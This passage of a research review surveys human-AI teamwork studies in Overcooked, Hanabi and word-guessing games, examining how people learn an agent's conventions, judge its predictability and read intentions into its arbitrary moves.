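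Some of this can be tested without a new experiment, because McDonald and Gonzalez's software can record every step and their data are public. If players were compensating, they should have been more likely to take over a delivery just after the agent had been slow or got stuck. A steady increase in takeovers unrelated to the agent's failures would point to one of the other explanations.

Changing partners after the 20th episode would separate task learning from partner learning. It could also reveal hidden skill, but only if the new partner were weak enough for a better cook to score higher than a newcomer.

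More than one explanation may be true. A player might take over a delivery because the agent got stuck, discover that delivering is fun, and keep doing it after the agent's route is clear. Averages over 23 people would also hide differences between those who compensated for the agent and those who just liked to deliver. The excluded participants could matter too. Some of the inactive ones were probably not trying, but others may have realized that the agent could manage without them and left the work to it instead of taking it over.

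### When players can choose the agent's role

People's preferences are easier to study if players can tell the agent what to do. In an earlier experiment in *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let players encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of two agent behaviors, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. They had trained the agent with random bonuses and penalties for these actions, so it learned to behave differently at each setting.

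The 116 participants played with three versions of this agent: one whose settings they could control, one whose settings they could see but not change, and one whose settings were hidden. Each person played on two of the five original layouts. On each layout, they played three rounds with each version, then chose a version for a tenth round. After every round, they rated their partner on a 21-point scale.

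McDonald and Gonzalez compared the ratings while holding the team's score constant. The table shows how much higher people rated the agent when they could see or control its settings than when the settings were hidden.

| Rating | Settings visible | Settings controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| Effective | +0.4 (not significant) | +1.6 |
| Enjoyable | +0.2 (not significant) | +1.4 |

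Players found the agent much more predictable when they could see its settings, and being able to change them added little. This control mattered more for how effective and enjoyable the agent seemed, raising both ratings slightly more than one extra soup per round did. On every layout, players were also most likely to choose the controllable agent for the final round. They liked an agent less when they thought it wasn't following its settings, especially when they had chosen those settings themselves.

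Self-ratings like these do not show whether people could predict the agent's next move. The section "Can people be taught an agent's failures before they meet them?" covers displays that show an agent's next move.

In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, people tended to choose settings for the last round that encouraged one behavior and discouraged the other, although different settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictability, because an agent with one main job is easier to anticipate than one that might do either job.

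Players may also not have known which settings scored best. Two behaviors with three options each allow nine combinations, and players had only three rounds with the controllable agent on each layout before making their final choice. Giving the agent one job is a sensible guess after trying only a third of the combinations, and it makes both cooks less likely to go for the same soup.

Choices differed on the other two layouts. In Forced Coordination, only the agent could put onions in the pot or deliver soups, and most people encouraged both. In Counter Circuit, people were split between encouraging both behaviors and having the agent handle onions but not deliveries, though neither choice gave the best average score. Players in the 20-episode study also took over deliveries. They may have been compensating for a weak agent, but here some people chose this arrangement in advance.

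### Following players from one episode to the next

Overcooked studies from 2019 to 2024 provide little evidence of how quickly players learn to work around an agent's habits. They mainly tested which training method produces the best partner for a stranger, so most report average scores rather than changes over episodes. In Carroll and colleagues' study, each of 60 people played all five layouts with one type of agent, but the researchers had trained a separate agent for each layout. A player who had learned one agent's route around Cramped Room therefore had a different agent as a partner in the next layout.

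In Liang and colleagues' study, the 80 participants scored higher in later rounds, even though the agent changed every round. This suggests they were learning the game itself, which is unsurprising since about half described themselves as new to Overcooked.

Many recent studies still give people little time with each agent:

- In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played six rounds, each with a different agent.
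- Participants in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* played only one game with each of three agents, although the games were long, partly to show how teams adapt within a game.
- The 30 participants in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) played once on each of three layouts with each of three agents, and filled in one questionnaire per agent.
- In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people played a single episode with each of six agents. They then rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way", which can record a bad habit but not whether the player would have learned to avoid it.

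*CooT* has a more suitable design, in which 36 people played eight episodes in a row with each of four agents. The repeated episodes were meant to let the agent build up experience of the player, and the researchers randomized the order of the agents to reduce the influence of people's own learning. Researchers could study that learning with the same design by comparing the first and eighth episodes with a fixed agent.

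*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to an episode-by-episode analysis. It used a kitchen with three possible salads, each needing one ingredient from the person's side and one from the agent's. The two players had to settle on the same salad without talking and deliver it within 40 seconds. If both picked a salad at random and stuck to it, they would agree a third of the time.

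Each of the 25 participants played two rounds of five episodes with each of two agents. With an agent called PACE, teams delivered the salad in 52% of episodes, and this rate stayed roughly flat within a round. With the researchers' own agent, teams delivered it in 80% of episodes overall, and the rate rose from episode to episode. The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.008).

Both agents could adapt to their partner, so the rise may reflect learning by the person, the agent or both. The flat result with PACE shows that a team may not improve over five episodes, even when the players only have to agree on one of three salads, possibly because both players kept adjusting. If the person picks lettuce and the agent picks tomato, and each then switches to the other's choice, they will disagree again. A fixed agent with a favorite salad would be easier to work with, because the player could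 see its choice in the first episode and copy it in the second.

The instructions also limited what people could learn. They told participants to expect a different partner in each of the four 200-second rounds, although each agent played two. Someone who had worked out an agent's preferences in one round therefore had no reason to use that knowledge when the same agent returned.

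## What do Hanabi players learn about an AI partner?

Hanabi players quickly decide how much they like an AI partner, but there is little evidence that they learn within a few games what its hints mean. They seem to interpret its hints much as they would a person's, which works well with some agents and badly with others. Most studies measured scores and opinions, which don't directly show whether a player understood the agent.

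### One misread hint

Suppose the red stack has reached 2, so it needs a red 3 next. The player holds five cards and knows nothing about them. The agent tells the player that their second card is red. The player takes this as the usual hint to play the card and plays it, expecting the red 3. The card is a red 4, so the team loses a life.

In the agent's convention, the hint meant "discard your fifth card", which was a yellow 1 the team no longer needed. Siu and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues for this Other-Play convention, but the cited paper describes an agent that uses every color hint to mean "play the fifth card". In both versions, the color is irrelevant and the hint can be about a card the agent didn't point to.

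| | If the player discards the fifth card | If the player plays the red card |
|---|---|---|
| Hint tokens | The discard wins back the token the hint cost | One fewer |
| Lives | No change | One fewer |
| Red 4 | Still in the player's hand | Lost |
| Useless yellow 1 | Gone | Still in the player's hand |

If the other red 4 is already in the discard pile, the red stack can never get past 3, and the best possible score falls by two points.

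To learn this convention, the player first has to give up the usual reading. Suppose playing the hinted card fails 10% of the time if the partner follows the usual convention, and 70% of the time if the hint has nothing to do with playing that card. These figures are close to those in *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), where pairs of human beginners failed at 12% of their plays and a simulated player choosing cards at random failed at about 71%.

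Each failure then divides the odds of the usual reading against the alternative by seven. A player who first thought the usual reading was twice as likely as the alternative would change their mind after one failure. An experienced player who thought it was 100 times as likely would still favor it after two failures, by about two to one. A third failure would change this player's mind, but it would also end the game.

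The player also has to work out what the hints mean. Suppose 40% of cards are safe to discard at any time. If the fifth card is safe to discard after each of three color hints in a row, that is weak evidence of a pattern, because there is a 28% chance that at least one of the five positions would be safe all three times by luck. After six hints, the chance is only 2%. The AI partners in Fukushima and colleagues' data gave about ten hints per game, so if half of an agent's hints named a color, six color hints would take a little over one game.

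In practice it would probably take longer. Players see their own cards only when they play or discard them, so someone who played the red card would not yet know that the fifth card was useless. They would have to remember its position until it left their hand, and think to check a card the agent had not pointed to.

The player could learn the convention much faster by watching how the agent responds to hints. An agent trained with copies of itself should read color hints the same way it gives them, so when the player names a color, the player should see the agent discard its own fifth card. If an ordinary partner would do this after 15% of color hints, it would do so three times in a row only 0.3% of the time. Three hints could therefore be enough to learn the convention, though the team might lose a good card with each one.

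Conventions can also differ in less strange ways. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes one instruction that tells an agent to play a card when its partner names the card's color, and another that tells it to play a card when its partner names the card's rank. "Blue" is a request to play only under the first instruction. Hu and colleagues found that one of their better Other-Play agents tended to use a color hint to mean "keep this card", or followed it with a rank hint to make the meaning clear. Experienced players don't usually do this, but Hu and colleagues considered it easy to understand.

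### The same risks with different partners

Fukushima and colleagues analyzed 2,040 two-player games in which 228 people played with three rule-based agents whose hints differ in how much they imply. Markus Eger and colleagues had recorded the games for a 2017 study. The Outer agent gives hints that add information, without considering how the person will react. Intentional chooses each hint to lead the person to a particular action. Full does the same, and also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

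As in the online games described earlier, the researchers calculated the literal risk of each card people played, meaning its chance of failure if hints are taken only at face value. They also calculated how often people would have failed by always playing the card with the lowest literal risk.

| | Full | Intentional | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal risk of the cards people played | 38.5% | 37.9% | 40.6% |
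| Actual failure rate | 14.4% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Failure rate if they had played the card with the lowest literal risk | 22.5% | 23.0% | 35.8% |
| Failure rate of plays made right after a hint | 7.6% | 8.3% | 30.8% |

People did much better with Full and Intentional than the literal information alone would have allowed. They did about as well with Outer as they would have by always choosing the card with the lowest literal risk, and the small difference could be due to chance.

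People did not seem to adjust to how little Outer's hints implied. With each of the three agents, they chose cards whose literal risk was about 7 percentage points higher than that of the safest card in their hand. Taking such risks is sensible with a partner whose hints imply more than they state, but someone who had learned how Outer hints should have taken fewer of them with Outer.

They had little chance to learn it, however, because the median participant played only two games and the software chose the agent at random for each game. Two participants had far more practice and made 53% of all plays. Excluding them barely changes the comparison between people's actual failure rate with Outer and the literal risk. But this doesn't show that the two had learned nothing, because when hints imply little, even a player who understands them perfectly can't do much better than the literal risk.

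People also had trouble with cards that no hint had pointed to. When they played such a card with one of these agents, it failed 84% of the time, though the literal risk was 72%. In games between two people, these plays failed only 22% of the time. The agents probably tended to point out playable cards, so a card they hadn't pointed out was more likely to fail than the literal risk suggested. A player who knew this habit would not have played those cards. Some of the 778 plays may also have come from people who no longer cared about the game.

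### Equal scores and unequal opinions

Hu and colleagues tested their Other-Play agent with 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with it and one with a self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. One game is too short to learn much about a partner, so these results mostly show how well each agent's habits matched what people already expected.

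Siu and colleagues gave people more time in their 2021 experiment. After a short practice game, 29 adults played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, the strong rule-based player. The researchers varied which agent came first and didn't tell participants which one they were playing with. After each game, participants rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" on a seven-point scale.

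Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, felt they understood it better and considered it the better Hanabi player. Three people scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with the Other-Play agent, yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Over three games, their totals were 57, 68 and 70 points with the Other-Play agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

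Scores rose from the first block of three games to the second (b = 5.28, p = 0.009), though 5.28 is not the average gain in points, because the statistical model included interactions between the block and other factors. Everyone changed partners between blocks, so the improvement can't have come from getting to know one partner. Players may have become better at Hanabi, more used to the interface, or better at playing with AI partners in general. For example, someone might have learned from the first agent not to assume that a hint means "play this card", and applied that to the second.

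Learning about a particular partner would have to appear within a block of games with the same agent. Scores tended to rise from game to game within a block, but the trend was not quite significant (p = 0.061). Even a clear rise could have come from general practice. The partner-change test described earlier could distinguish practice from learning about the partner if some players had kept their first agent for all six games.

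Hanabi scores are also a noisy measure of learning, since some decks are much harder than others. Siu and colleagues let the decks vary so that their results would not depend on a few particular deals. With only three games per partner, one unusually easy or hard deck could hide what a player had learned.

### Experts and players who gave up

Siu and colleagues compared 19 people who rated their own Hanabi experience above 5 out of 7 with 10 who rated it lower. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the more experienced group gave the Other-Play agent lower ratings for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. Most of these differences were larger than one standard deviation.

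Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognizing familiar situations, and that this doesn't work with a partner who acts in unfamiliar ways. Part of a Hanabi expert's knowledge is what other players mean, such as the written conventions of the online players that Fukushima and Puphal studied. As with the misread hint, an expert who is confident in the usual meaning has more to unlearn than a novice who was only guessing.

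But experts may also have been harsher because they noticed more of the agent's mistakes. Experience correlated with score at 0.25 in games with SmartBot and 0.19 in games with the Other-Play agent. Siu and colleagues point out that only the first correlation was significant, but the difference between the two is too small to show that experts could not use their knowledge with the Other-Play agent.

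Some players gave up on working with the Other-Play agent. After it ignored several hints, one complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Participants' comments suggested that people often reported a low mental workload with this agent because they were frustrated and had stopped trying. A low reported workload can therefore mean either that a player finds an agent easy to understand or that they have stopped trying to understand it.

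A player who gives up and stops giving hints also loses evidence of how the agent responds to them. But it can be reasonable to stop looking for hidden meanings in the agent's hints. People who played with Outer would have done about as well by choosing the card that was safest on the literal information. Doing the same with Full or Intentional would be a mistake, because looking for the intention behind a hint made failures much less common with those agents.

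### Learned agents that people like

A larger experiment by the same group contradicts one possible reading of the 2021 result, that people prefer partners that follow human-written rules. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play four games with one agent and then four with another. The first game with each was practice and did not count.

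Of the eight agents, the three trained with *Off-Belief Learning* received some of the highest ratings. This method starts with an agent that interprets past moves as if its partner had chosen them at random, so it infers little from a hint beyond the hint's literal content. A second agent then learns to play as if its partner were the first agent, and so on.

The higher levels use implied meanings. When Fukushima and colleagues had the fourth level play with a copy of itself, the cards it played had a literal risk of 22%, but only 2.5% failed. People therefore don't need a partner whose hints are purely literal. They may find these agents easier to understand because the implied meanings build on literal ones instead of being arbitrary, though the ratings can't confirm this.

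SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings in the later study. Siu and colleagues write that this largely agrees with their 2021 study, but that study found a strong preference for SmartBot. Participants' experience with Hanabi may explain the difference. Two-thirds of the 2021 participants counted as experts, while only 93 of the 241 participants in the later study rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or more out of 7. The novices in 2021 also rated the two agents about equally.

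Team scores only weakly predicted participants' opinions of their AI partner. The researchers added up answers to six questions about teamwork, understanding, trust and predictability to get a rating of up to 35 points. This rating had a correlation of 0.35 with the team's score, or 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded. With that agent excluded, score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings, and ten more points in the game went with about two more points in the rating. The relationship was weak even though participants had a financial reason to care about the score, earning an extra dollar for each point they averaged in the games that counted.

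Siu and colleagues also measured how strongly each agent's moves depended on its partner's previous move. Agents whose moves depended moderately on their partner's got the best ratings. The researchers suggest that the most reactive agents relied on short-term coordination that people couldn't follow. But this pattern comes from only eight agents, which differed in many other ways.

### The moves people questioned

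Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed "questionable". The researchers gave no examples, to avoid influencing what people flagged. They then checked how many clicks followed one of two obvious mistakes, either discarding a card known to be playable or playing a card known to be unplayable.

The first mistake accounted for 13% of the clicks that followed a discard, and the second accounted for 43% of those that followed a play. Players seem to have noticed both mistakes readily, since in games between AI agents, every agent except the random one made each mistake in about 1% of its moves or fewer.

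Agents that discarded playable cards more often also got lower ratings. Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point rise in the rate of this mistake goes with a 9-point drop in the rating. That extrapolates beyond their data, though, since no agent except the random one made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves.

The remaining clicks, 87% of those after discards and 57% of those after plays, may reveal more about quirks. They marked moves that looked wrong to the player but were neither of the two obvious mistakes. Some of these moves were probably other kinds of mistake, while others may have followed a convention the player didn't know.

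These clicks could also help researchers study learning. A player who has worked out why the agent makes a strange move should stop flagging it in later games. Frustrated players might also stop using the button, so researchers would have to check whether the player had begun to respond correctly to the move.

### A human, a rule-based agent and a learned agent

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers, and a learned agent called Rainbow. They then rated each partner on a six-point scale.

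| Rating | Human | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Predictability item | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Students rated the rule-based agent as no less predictable than a person and only slightly less cooperative. They rated the learned agent, Rainbow, much lower on both. This is consistent with the good ratings for Off-Belief agents, because Rainbow had trained only with Piers, and Attig and colleagues note that agents trained with a single partner usually make more mistakes with others. The low ratings therefore don't show that people dislike learned agents in general.

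After the two games but before the questionnaire, the researchers told the students whether their partner had been a person or an AI. This couldn't affect how they played, but their opinions of AI could have affected their ratings. That is less of a problem for comparing the two agents, since the students knew both were AI.

### What a predictability rating can show

Ratings show how well people feel they understand a partner, which matters if they can choose whom to work with. But this feeling is hard to separate from their general opinion of the partner. In Attig and colleagues' Hanabi data, answers to all the cooperativity questions, including the one about predictability, tended to rise and fall together, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation. Students who thought a partner was competent also tended to rate it as more cooperative, with correlations between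 0.67 and 0.84. A low predictability rating may therefore partly reflect a dislike of playing with the agent.

A rating can also fall as a player's knowledge improves. Suppose a player assumes that the agent's color hints mean "play this card", and the first two cards happen to be playable. The player gives the agent 6 out of 7 for predictability. The next two color hints lead to failed plays, so the player concludes that color hints don't mean "play" and lowers the rating to 3. The player now has a better mental model, but someone judging it by the rating would think it had become worse.

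Predictability is also different from skill. An agent that discarded its oldest card on every turn would be predictable but a terrible partner. A player who knew what it would do might still rate its teamwork low, so a combined score like the one in the 2025 study could hide the player's ability to predict the agent.

To test knowledge of a convention directly, researchers could pause the game after a hint and ask the player what move the hint signals. For an agent trained in self-play, they could compare the answer with the move a copy of the agent makes when given the same hint in the player's seat. After the misread hint, the copy would discard its fifth card. Asking in every game would show how many hints a player needs to learn the convention, even if an unlucky deck kept the team's score low.

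## Why do people read intentions into an agent's arbitrary moves?

People look for a purpose behind an agent's moves because that is how they understand each other, and it usually works with human partners. An agent with odd habits from training may make moves that serve no purpose, but people who expect a purpose can often find one anyway. They also make the opposite mistake and dismiss meaningful moves. The most direct evidence comes from a word-guessing game in which the less successful players were more inclined to credit the agent with a memory it didn't have.

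### Working backward from a move to a goal

In *inverse planning*, an observer imagines what an agent would do if it had each of several goals, and then asks which goal best explains what it did. For a goal g and an action a,

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g).

The probability of a goal given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given the goal, times the goal's *prior*, which is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the action. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* explains that this reasoning assumes people choose actions likely to achieve their goals. Under that assumption, even one action can reveal a lot about a person's goal.

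*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with 37 people who watched three hunters move around a grid. A hunter could catch a hare alone for one point, or team up with at least one other hunter to catch a stag for 20 points, which they shared. A step toward a stag makes little sense for a hunter working alone, so it suggests the hunter expects help. After only a few moves, people's judgments about who was cooperating were close to those of an algorithm based on the formula.

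Shum and colleagues calculated P(a | g) much as Brooks and Szafir calculated the probability of a move, but with e^(βQ) in place of e^Q. Q is again the expected reward, and β is how much the observer trusts the hunter to choose well. At a high β, the observer expects the hunter to pick the best move almost every time. When β is zero, the observer considers every move equally likely whatever the goal, and so can't infer what the hunter wants from its moves.

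The zero case gives the observer another explanation to consider, "this move means nothing". Suppose an agent has five possible moves, so an arbitrary move has a 20% chance of being the one it made. If the agent meant something, the chance of that move is 30%. A person who gives the "means nothing" explanation a prior of 5% ends up with

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. Someone who starts at 50% ends up at 40%. The move itself is only weak evidence of a purpose, and nearly all of the difference between these two people comes from what they expected before they saw it. The Hanabi players who flagged moves as questionable faced the same choice between a hidden meaning and none.

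Seeing more moves should help a person recognize that an agent is moving at random, but only if they look for one goal that explains all the moves. Suppose there are five equally likely goals, and each leads to its own favorite move 80% of the time and to each of the other four moves 5% of the time. If the agent makes four different moves in a row, that sequence is about 20 times more likely if the agent is choosing at random among the five moves than if it is pursuing one goal. A person who began with a 5% estimate that the moves were random should now think it about as likely as not. But if the person assumes a new goal for every move, each move has a 20% chance under both explanations, and the estimate stays at 5% however long they watch.

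If an agent makes the same move four times, a lasting goal explains the repetition about 50 times better than chance does, so a pointless habit looks like strong evidence of a purpose. To recognize the habit, a person has to consider a third explanation, that the agent always does this, and see it in a situation where a purposeful agent would do something else. Standing in the agent's way in Cramped Room created such a situation, because an agent trying to deliver the soup would have gone around.

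Shum and colleagues give a good reason for explaining behavior by goals rather than habits. "Bob likes ice cream" predicts what Bob will do somewhere new, while "Bob often goes left, then up" is useful only in places he has already been. With human partners, looking for goals probably helps far more often than it misleads.

### How strongly do people expect a purpose?

People readily see agency in minimal nonhuman stimuli that behave in the right way, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper also describes the *ELIZA effect*, named after an early chatbot whose users took superficial cues in its language as signs of understanding. Across five studies, *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) found that people judged concrete, low-level behaviors intentional regardless of what they knew about the actor's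 state of mind. A step across a kitchen or a one-word hint is this kind of behavior.

Unpredictable behavior can strengthen people's expectation that an agent acts for a reason, when it ought to weaken it. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes research by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues in which people read about gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably, and attributed more humanlike qualities to the unpredictable ones. According to *Seeing Minds in Others*, people also turn to intentional explanations when they feel they lack control or suspect that what they are seeing is random. People may therefore be most tempted to look for a reason behind an agent's most arbitrary moves.

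It is less clear that being busy makes people more likely to see intention. On one account, people see intention automatically and need mental effort to conclude that something was unintended. An Overcooked player who is watching three pots should then see more purpose in a partner's moves than someone with time to think. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, tested this prediction by taxing people's working memory while they judged ambiguous actions. They found no effect in either of their two experiments.

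People also expect less of an AI than of a person, at least in conversation. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) had 59 people read short exchanges in Chinese. In one, a speaker says they ate fried chicken all day, and the reply praises them for eating so healthily. The researchers scripted all the replies, but half the readers believed they came from another person and half believed they came from an AI companion.

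When these odd replies came from a person, readers took them as irony about 70% of the time and as a misunderstanding about 15% of the time. When they came from an AI, the figures were about 55% and 39%. The words were identical, so the difference must come from what readers expected of the speaker.

Readers still most often took the AI's replies as ironic. And a speaker who misunderstands is still trying to answer, which isn't quite the same as meaning nothing. The readers never interacted with the companion themselves, so the study doesn't show whether their expectations would have changed with experience.

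### Bad hints and good excuses

In the game Passcode, one player knows a target word and gives one-word hints, and the other guesses after each hint. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) studied how people understood WordBot, an agent that had learned the game using word associations, a database of common knowledge and reinforcement learning.

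WordBot never used anything from past games, and it rarely adjusted its hints after wrong guesses within a game. About 29% of its hints were synonyms and 11% were antonyms. Its knowledge varied by topic. Gero and colleagues judged 11% of its hints about food to be bad, compared with 35% of those about places, and it had no information about pop culture.

For the target word "paris", WordBot gave the hints "city", "usa" and "plant". Gero and colleagues take this as a sign that it had very little information about Paris. But Texas has a city called Paris, and *Paris* is also a genus of plants. WordBot took account of words with several meanings, so these hints may have had a basis. Or this may be an excuse that a generous player would invent, because connections are easy to find once you know the answer, whether or not they had anything to do with the hints.

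In the first study, 11 people recruited from IBM played alone or in pairs and thought aloud. They played five games as the giver and five as the guesser, with WordBot in the other role. Gero and colleagues sorted 100 of the players' remarks by topic. The largest group, 18 remarks, concerned unexpected moves and the confusion or distrust they caused. Another 16 concerned looking for patterns in the hints or guesses. One player worried that there might be "a pattern that we were totally missing".

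Some players were slow to fault WordBot, and justified its hints even when looking back at clearly unhelpful ones. Others blamed it at once and were slow to admit that they might have misread a sensible hint. Antonyms often caused trouble. A player who got both "chill" and "hectic" was confused, though the pair is less strange to someone who knows that WordBot may hint at a word with its opposite.

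Always trusting the hints and always distrusting them are each right some of the time. A player who always trusts them will go wrong mainly on places, and one who always distrusts them will go wrong mainly on food. If a bad hint counts as arbitrary, a player's prior for "this hint means nothing" should be about 11% for food words and 35% for places. With the likelihoods from the earlier example, the chance that a puzzling hint is meaningless would then be 8% for a food word and 26% for a place.

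Passcode also lets players correct some mistakes. Players often changed their minds about WordBot when they saw the target word, because they could then check whether the hints had made sense. This is much harder when the card that would explain a move stays hidden, as with the misread Hanabi hint.

### What the less successful players believed

In the second study, 89 online workers played only as guessers, with up to five guesses per word. They played five or ten games and then answered questions about WordBot. Gero and colleagues split the players into two groups at the median number of wins. Higher numbers in the table mean players believed a statement more strongly.

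| Belief about WordBot | More successful players | Less successful players | p | What WordBot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts hints to guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.02 | Rarely |
| Remembers past games | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.01 | Never |
| Gives many antonyms | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 11% of hints |
| Gives many synonyms | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.62 | 29% of hints |
| Knows about places | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.09 | 35% of hints bad |
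| Knows about food | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.26 | 11% of hints bad |
| Knows about pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.16 | No knowledge |

The less successful players were more inclined to think that WordBot remembered past games and responded to their guesses, while the more successful players were unsure or doubtful. Gero and colleagues conclude that the less successful players overestimated WordBot's abilities.

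The less successful group also gave the higher answer to every question. Some of them may have agreed with any statement in the survey, though their answer about synonyms was almost the same as the other group's. With seven questions, p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 are suggestive but not strong evidence.

Neither group seems to have learned WordBot's error boundary. Its hints about places were bad three times as often as its hints about food, but the less successful players rated its knowledge of both equally, at 4.8, and the more successful players saw only a slight difference. Gero and colleagues suggest that players may not have seen enough of the agent to notice.

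People who played ten games gave no better answers than people who played five. With fewer than 50 people in a typical group, the study could have missed a small improvement. But the extra games may also have given players little useful evidence. Suppose the first hint is "city", the player guesses "London", and the next hint is "usa". WordBot would probably have given that hint after any guess, but it looks like a correction of "London". Since almost any second hint narrows down the possibilities, an agent that ignores guesses can look responsive throughout a game. To find out whether the agent is responding to guesses, a player would need to see the same target word again and make different guesses.

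### Does understanding win games, or does winning bring understanding?

Gero and colleagues found that winning and understanding were correlated, but their survey doesn't show which caused the other. Understanding could help players win. A player who takes "usa" as a correction will drop every city outside the United States and never guess Paris. A player who knows that WordBot isn't responding will weigh all the hints equally and may allow for one being bad.

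Losing could also produce the false belief. A player who wins on the second guess sees only one hint that follows a wrong guess, while a player who loses sees four. Losing players therefore see more sequences that look like adjustment. They also have more unexplained hints and feel less in control, conditions in which people tend to look for intentions.

A third possibility is that something else, such as careful attention to the hints, led to both more wins and better answers. Gero and colleagues found no relation between win rate and age, education, being a native English speaker, or familiarity with word games, coding or machine learning, so attention and effort remain possible explanations.

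An experiment with a music recommender offers some support for the first explanation. According to Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022), in *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is*, Kulesza and colleagues found that a 15-minute tutorial helped people understand the recommender better, correct it more easily and feel more satisfied. Because the researchers changed people's understanding directly, the better results can't have caused it. The same approach would work in Passcode. Telling a random half of the players that WordBot ignores their guesses would test whether understanding helps them win, and giving a random half easier words would test whether winning changes what they believe.

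### "So maybe it learned?"

Villareale and colleagues watched similar beliefs form in iNNk, a drawing game with an AI opponent. One player draws a word, and their human teammate has to guess it before a neural network does. Ten pairs of students who knew little or nothing about AI played three matches each, at least 18 rounds in all. They talked as they played, and a researcher interviewed them after each match.

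One pair discovered that drawing upside down fooled the network. When it later recognized one of these drawings, a player said, "Oh, okay. So maybe it learned?" By the end, both players thought it had learned their strategy, and one compared it to a chess program that studies its opponent's moves. The network had already trained on a public collection of 40 million drawings, so it was probably not learning from this pair.

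A single failure was little reason to think so. If an upside-down drawing fools the network 80% of the time, at least one of five such drawings will fail to fool it about two-thirds of the time. Some drawings also look the same either way up, such as a drawing of a donut, which was one of the words in the game.

Another pair suspected after the first match that the network was learning, but concluded by the end that it wasn't. These players built each new idea on what they had noticed before. The first pair tended to react to the latest result and went through 11 ideas about the network, which resembles reading a separate goal into each move. Villareale and colleagues did not set out to compare the accuracy of these approaches, so the interviews can't show that either is better in that respect. They also asked pairs to stop using a strategy that seemed to work, which gave players fewer chances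 to test an idea by repeating it.

Villareale and colleagues suggest that the game may have encouraged the belief, because it presented the network as another player with the same job as the human guesser. That could lead players to expect the network to learn as a person would. But people don't always expect this of an AI. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) cites a study by Ashktorab and colleagues in which players were more likely to think their teammate was an AI if it failed to adapt.

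### Partners that do remember

People who believe a chatbot remembers earlier exchanges are sometimes right. As *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains, a model's weights don't change while people use it, but it can draw on anything earlier in the current conversation that still fits in its context window. The product around it may also store notes and add them to later conversations.

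The first mistake rarely shows in what people type. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) examined programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant that kept nothing between sessions. In 450 of them, a user seemed to expect an ability the assistant lacked. Only eight of these involved memory of an earlier session, compared with 221 that involved internet access. More users may have believed the assistant remembered them, since a person can assume this without mentioning it, but the service had no user accounts, which gave people little reason to expect a memory.

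A substantial group of the users interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) made the second mistake. They thought that a chatbot with lasting memory forgot everything when a conversation ended, so some started a new chat to "reset" it when it got stuck.

A partner's style can also affect whether it seems to be adapting. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) paired people with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a game where one partner describes an abstract figure and the other picks it out of a grid. Partners swapped roles over 50 rounds and saw each figure five times, so they could settle on short names.

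In their second experiment, Jones and colleagues told one version of the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. People rated this version much higher than the standard one for adapting to them and for using their shared history. Accuracy rose only slightly (p = 0.04), and partners did not reuse each other's wording significantly more (p = 0.126).

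Part of what felt like adaptation may thus have been the model following an instruction to use fewer words, which it would have done with anyone. But the impression had some basis, because this version also reused more of an earlier description if it had worked. The standard version had not done this with human partners in the first experiment. A rating of "adapted to me" cannot distinguish adapting to a partner from following the instruction.

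### When a meaningless signal becomes useful

Deciding that a signal means nothing can also be a mistake, because its value may change. Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, explored this with an agent that learned during play. The pilot study's only participant belonged to the research team and knew how the agents worked, so the study illustrates what can happen, not what people usually do.

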